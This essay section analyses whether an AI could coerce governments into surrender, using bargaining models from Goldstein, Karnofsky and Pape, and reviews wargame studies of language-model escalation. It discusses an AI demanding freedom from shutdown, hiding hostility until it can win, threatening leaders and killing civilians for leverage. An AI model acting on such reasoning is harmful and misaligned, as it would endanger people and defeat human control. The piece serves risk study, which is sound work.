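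Writers on AI takeover have said little about surrender. In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) complains that the best-known thinkers on AI risk focus on an AI that pursues its assigned aim disastrously, and neglect one that attacks humans on purpose because it sees them as a threat. But the attacker he describes aims to eliminate people, so they would have nothing to concede. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* covers threats and deals, but mainly between AIs.

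*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) comes closest to addressing this section's question. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, calls it the first careful analysis of a possible war between AI and humanity. He asks why such a war might start and why the two sides might fail to limit it. He does not ask whether killing civilians would make governments give in, but several of his arguments are relevant.

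### What surrender costs

Pape's formula predicts a concession when *R*, the value of resisting, falls below zero. An AI's demands might cost a government far more than a lost province, so surrender needs a term of its own. In the following extension, which is not Pape's, *S* is the value of surrendering, and the target yields only if

*R* < *S*

Suppose a government values resisting at minus 7. It will surrender if it values surrendering at minus 5, because it loses less that way, but it will fight on if it values surrendering at minus 50, although it expects to do badly either way.

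Goldstein compares war with a deal in much the same way, using a standard model from political science. Two sides dispute a stock of resources worth 1. War destroys a share *d* of it, and the winner takes the rest. A side with probability *p* of winning expects *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting. If the chances are even and war would destroy a fifth, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Any division that gives each side more than 0.4 is better for both than war. In the model, the two sides make peace unless they disagree about their chances or cannot trust each other to keep the bargain.

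Trust can enter the value of surrender too. Suppose surrender costs a government 5 if the AI keeps its promise to stop and 100 if it does not, and *q* is the probability that it keeps the promise. Then

*S* = −5*q* − 100(1 − *q*)

The worse resisting looks, the less trust the government needs before surrender becomes the better choice.

| Value of resisting | Lowest *q* at which surrender is no worse |
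|---|---|
| −7 | 98% |
| −30 | 74% |
| −60 | 42% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that an attacker can partly make up for a doubtful promise by inflicting more pain. The effect is limited, though, if a broken promise would mean human extinction. If the government counted extinction as a loss of 1,000, it would need to be about 94 per cent sure that the AI would keep its promise before surrendering, even when resisting was worth minus 60.

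### Power and demands

Governments have conceded most often when their military plans were failing. An AI that could defeat human forces would put any government in that position, and history suggests that the government would then concede whether or not the AI attacked cities. If the AI could kill civilians but not stop armies from reaching its hardware, it would be more like the attackers in Pape's six clearest cases of punishment, who all failed.

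But leaders act on what they believe about their chances, and Goldstein gives several reasons to expect them to misjudge an AI. Its scores on standard tests cannot be used to calculate its probability of winning a war. Nobody has fought a war against an AI before, and the AI's strengths and weaknesses may be unlike those of any army. He also expects people to be overconfident, because those who think of AI as an obedient tool may not take it seriously as an opponent.

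Overconfidence can leave no deal that both sides would accept. Suppose war would still destroy a fifth of the resources, but the AI thinks it has a 0.7 chance of winning and the humans think they have a 0.6 chance. The AI then expects 0.56 of the resources from war and the humans expect 0.48, which adds up to more than there is to divide. Fighting would correct some of these errors, so an AI's first strikes might persuade governments mostly by showing them how strong it was. In Pape's terms that would be denial, even if most of the victims were civilians.

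An AI might demand less than a state would, or much more. Goldstein suggests that AIs may place little value on land, and Pape thinks governments seldom give up land they can still defend. An AI that wanted money or computing hardware might be asking for something a government could spare.

Goldstein worries more about two other demands, a right for the AI to improve itself and freedom from an off-switch. Conceding either would make the AI more powerful and leave humans less able to refuse its next demand. Czechoslovakia was similarly less able to resist Germany after giving up territory under the Munich agreement. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise, because even a limited right to self-improvement would give the AI more power.

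### Would anyone believe it would stop?

An AI would probably find it harder than a state to give a believable assurance. Goldstein's main reason is that AI systems keep getting more capable, sometimes in sudden jumps, as developers use more data and computing power, and they might eventually speed up their own improvement. An AI may therefore have reason to abandon a bargain within a year of making it.

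In the example with even chances, suppose the humans accept half the resources instead of fighting, and the AI's chance of winning later rises to 0.9. The humans can then expect only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 from a war, so the AI can demand nearly everything. Leaders who foresee this may prefer to fight while they still have a fair chance. States have reasoned this way before, and Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor. The argument is weaker for a government that has already lost most of its forces, since it gains nothing by fighting early.

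Governments also could not check the AI's intentions. The Center on Long-Term Risk's model starts from open-source game theory, in which programs can read each other's code and make promises that depend on what they find. Officials cannot read present AI systems this way. Goldstein notes that training produces strategies nobody wrote down, and that researchers have little insight into how a system will pursue its goals.

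An AI could still earn some trust through its behaviour. If it dealt with governments one at a time, it would have a reason to spare the first to surrender, because the others would be watching. A country that had complied and been left alone for a year would be better evidence than any promise. But the AI would lose this reason to behave well once the last government had given in, and leaders could foresee this.

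### Endurance and retaliation

Governments under attack often hope to outlast the attacker, as Japan's generals did in 1945. An AI has no voters and no bereaved families, so a government would have much less hope of outlasting it. A government that could neither defeat the AI nor outlast it would have lost two of the usual reasons for refusing to surrender.

But an AI needs electricity, hardware and repairs, and perhaps people to do the repairs. Attacks on cities could damage all of these. Goldstein points out that data centres may stand inside human cities, which would make it hard for humans to attack the AI without killing civilians. That would also make it hard for the AI to devastate a city without harming itself.

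Open attacks would also reveal the AI's hostility. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, accepts that if everyone could see that AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few places that housed most of the servers. The AIs in his scenario therefore mostly behave themselves until they can win decisively. An AI that killed civilians to improve its bargaining position would give up this concealment, so it would have good reason to wait until it could survive the response.

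Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because each can retaliate in kind. Goldstein doubts that this restraint would carry over to a war with an AI, since there may be no AI civilians for humans to hold hostage. In his illustrative game, each side chooses between limited and total war. Each gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does better by choosing limited war only if it expects the other to do the same.

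States have built that expectation around conspicuous lines such as coasts, borders and the difference between soldiers and civilians. An AI might have nothing comparable on its own side. Goldstein mentions one remedy, from a 1955 article by the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed publishing lists of what would be destroyed in return for each attack. Humans might, for example, announce which computing cluster they would destroy for each city the AI destroyed.

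Being safe from retaliation would make an AI more willing to attack cities, but it would do little to make governments surrender. Most of the attackers on Pape's list were already fairly safe from retaliation, and most of them failed. A government that could destroy an AI's computing cluster would also usually do better to destroy it than to threaten to, because losing the cluster would weaken the AI's ability to fight.

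### Who could surrender?

For Japan to surrender, its government had to decide to and its armed forces had to obey. An AI that wanted something from a single government would need the same two things. To keep anyone from switching it off, it would need compliance from every government that could do so, and from many companies.

Unanimity is hard to get even when each government is inclined to yield. If ten governments decided independently and each was 90 per cent likely to comply, there would be only about a 35 per cent chance that all ten would comply (0.9 to the tenth power). But real governments would influence one another. One surrender could frighten others into following, or a government could refuse in the hope that someone else would defeat the AI first.

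A government that surrendered to an AI could have more trouble getting its forces to obey than Japan's did in 1945. Japanese officers who wanted to fight on believed that surrender would destroy the *kokutai*. Officers who believed that surrender to an AI would end in human extinction would have a stronger reason to disobey, and a small group with the right weapons or access could break the agreement. The AI might then punish people even though their government had met every demand.

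The AI might be much better than a human conqueror at detecting disobedience, and it could leave existing rulers in place to enforce its orders, as Germany did with Hácha. Karnofsky also suggests that AIs could use threats to win over key individuals, such as political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs. If a president secretly obeyed an AI, the government would not have capitulated, but the AI might still get what it wanted. The AI would have to keep such leaders alive and able to communicate, which is a reason not to open the war with strikes on governments.

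### The case for capitulation

Governments would be most likely to give in to an AI that had already beaten the forces sent against it and demanded something people could survive losing. Suppose two or three countries have accepted its terms and their inhabitants are unharmed. The next country it threatens still has a working government and an obedient army, but its leaders expect the AI to destroy their cities within days. They cannot defeat or outlast it, and they have seen it keep its word. General Winkelman's surrender in May 1940 is the closest historical parallel.

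An AI could also be more like a nuclear power than a conventional bomber, because the scale and speed of the harm would leave people less time to leave their cities. The target gave way in all four of Pape's nuclear cases. Four cases are too few to establish much, and the demands in the Suez and Cuban crises were limited. But they are a reason not to assume that conventional bombing's poor record would apply to a much more destructive attacker.

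People might also find an AI's threats easier to believe than a human leader's. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can gain credibility because humans have less control over them. An AI's threats could be even more credible, since no human adviser could talk it out of an attack. That would help convince governments that it would carry out its threats, but not that it would stop if they surrendered.

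### The case against

If an AI were powerful enough to make resistance hopeless, its promises would also be hard to trust. A state that breaks its word may face new enemies or another war, but an AI that could defeat every army would have nothing to fear from either. As its power grew, both resisting and surrendering would look worse to a government, which would yield only if resisting looked worse than surrendering. Military superiority was the best predictor of concessions in Pape's cases, but it might predict much less here, because most of his targets could expect their people to survive a surrender.

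The Spanish Republicans also refused to surrender in 1939, when they feared reprisals. If leaders believed that surrender would lead to extinction, even a one per cent chance of victory could be worth a terrible war.

Ordinary people would probably agree with their leaders. In Nazi Germany, surrender threatened the leaders much more than most of the population, so bombing had at least some chance of turning the two against each other. If an AI's victory might kill everyone, surrender would threaten leaders and citizens alike. Citizens would have little reason to press their government to accept terms they expected to be fatal.

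Attacks on populations would strengthen that expectation. An AI that had just killed a million people as a demonstration would have shown how little human life mattered to it. States that bomb civilians have always had this problem, but their victims could usually draw on experience to make a reasonable guess at what the attacker wanted and what life under its rule would be like. Nobody would have such experience of an AI.

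How much weight each case deserves depends mostly on what the AI demands. Capitulation looks plausible if the AI makes one limited demand of one losing government, but much less likely if it demands that humanity give up its ability to resist in future, as in most accounts of AI takeover.

### An AI that needs no consent

A sufficiently powerful AI might have no reason to seek anyone's surrender. Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity, leaving everyone dead, enslaved or forcibly contained. In Schelling's terms, this would be brute force rather than coercion.

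He does not assume that the AIs would be much cleverer than people. In his example, developers train a human-level AI in about 2036, using 10³⁰ computing operations. Each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second to run, so the computing power used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or several hundred million copies for a year each. That number of copies is equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money and buy more hardware.

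These figures measure labour rather than military strength, and they depend on uncertain estimates of future computing. Karnofsky also assumes that AIs would coordinate against humans, so his figures are not evidence that such a war is likely. They do make it easier to see how an AI could win one without persuading any government to surrender.

Threats still matter at an earlier stage of his scenario. He imagines AIs building a secure base with enough destructive power and enough human allies that people hesitate to attack it, as they would many small countries today. This is deterrence, which Schelling thought easier than compellence. Governments would only have to leave the base alone, which they could do without announcing a surrender or ordering anyone to lay down arms. For an AI, deterrence seems a more promising use of the power to hurt than forcing governments to capitulate.

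Goldstein accepts that his model stops being useful when one side is much stronger, and compares that situation to humans stepping on anthills. A commenter on the version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* posted to the forum LessWrong goes further, objecting that an AI disaster would be more like a hurricane or an incoming asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with, than a war between rivals.

In the model, a much stronger AI might still prefer a deal if war would destroy much of what it wants. Suppose it has a 0.99 chance of winning, but the war would destroy a fifth of what it wants. It expects 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792 from fighting, and the humans expect 0.008. Surrender would save the remaining 0.2, and the AI could keep nearly all of that. If it could win while destroying only one per cent, it would gain almost nothing from a surrender. Goldstein expects the costs of war to fall as the gap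 in power widens.

An AI that could already win would have the most reason to seek a surrender if it needed things a war would destroy, such as working power stations and the people who run them. But it would then also have a reason not to attack the population, because each attack would destroy some of what it needed.

### Language models as heads of state

Researchers have run simulated crises in which language models play national leaders. An early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), had the same model control eight imaginary nations as they interacted over 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn a nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. The simulations began after an invasion, after a cyberattack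 or without a crisis.

"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in wargame simulations. All five escalated to some degree, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The study measured escalation, not whether threats made opponents comply, and its models are now several generations old.

Payne, a scholar at King's College London, did count the responses to threats. He had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's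 capital and population centres. The action did not have to match the announcement, and both sides moved at the same time.

| What one side did | Number | Opponent de-escalated on the next turn |
|---|---|---|
| Made a conditional threat ("if you do this, we will do that") | 285 | 27% |
| Took a nuclear-level action, usually short of using a weapon | 268 | 25% |
| Used nuclear weapons | 28 | 14% |

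The last figure comes from Payne's appendix, and his main text gives 18 per cent. Either way, a large majority of threats and attacks did not make the opponent back off. Payne concludes that threats "more often provoke counter-escalation than compliance", but this goes further than his count of conditional threats supports, because the other 73 per cent of those cases include opponents who carried on at the same level.

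Even the 27 per cent overstates compliance, because de-escalating meant choosing a less aggressive action, which falls far short of accepting a demand. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from symbolic gestures to surrender, and no model chose one in any game. The most accommodating action the models took was returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7 per cent of their actions.

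The count has other limitations. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 conditional threats and often failed to act on them, so the result mostly reflects how opponents treated one unreliable player. Payne also gives no comparable figure for turns without a threat. The threats had a sizeable effect if opponents would otherwise have de-escalated a tenth of the time, but almost none if they would have done so a quarter of the time anyway.

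The rules and written scenarios also encouraged the models to escalate. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two sides' actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Backing down therefore usually meant losing territory. The models were told in one scenario that showing weakness would make allies defect, and in another that defeat would mean prison or execution for the country's leaders. A model that refused to concede may have been following its instructions sensibly.

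The game's scoring left out civilians, which is the biggest problem with using it to judge punishment. It tracked territory and military strength, but a player lost no points for the people its decisions killed. A threat to destroy cities could influence a model only if the model gave weight to imaginary victims who did not affect the result. In terms of Pape's formula, the game modeled the probability of success and the military costs of fighting, but it hardly measured the suffering that is supposed to make punishment work.

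The results also varied with the situation. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of the eight that ended at a fixed turn. It used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne notes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios that included them. Even so, these differences make it risky to treat any of his averages as a fixed trait of a model.

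Human governments are probably more willing to concede than these players, because real leaders and their families can die in the war, and because leaders answer to colleagues, armies and citizens. Each of Payne's states was a single model with nobody to overrule or disobey it, so the game could not reproduce the three-to-three split in Tokyo or the emperor's intervention.

Some evidence supports this difference. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who gave models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive. Rivera and colleagues report earlier research in which wargames that relied heavily on computers were more likely to end in nuclear use, perhaps because the programs did not account for the non-material harms of war. They also warn against treating their own results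 as strong evidence of how such systems would behave in general.

The games may be slightly better evidence of how an AI would behave as an attacker. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announced intentions 84 per cent of the time. At higher levels, it went beyond what it had announced in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. If an attacker behaved like this, its stated intentions would be least reliable at high levels of escalation, when a government would most need to know whether it would stop. But Payne's rules allowed bluffing, and the models were playing human leaders from written biographies rather than pursuing their own aims.
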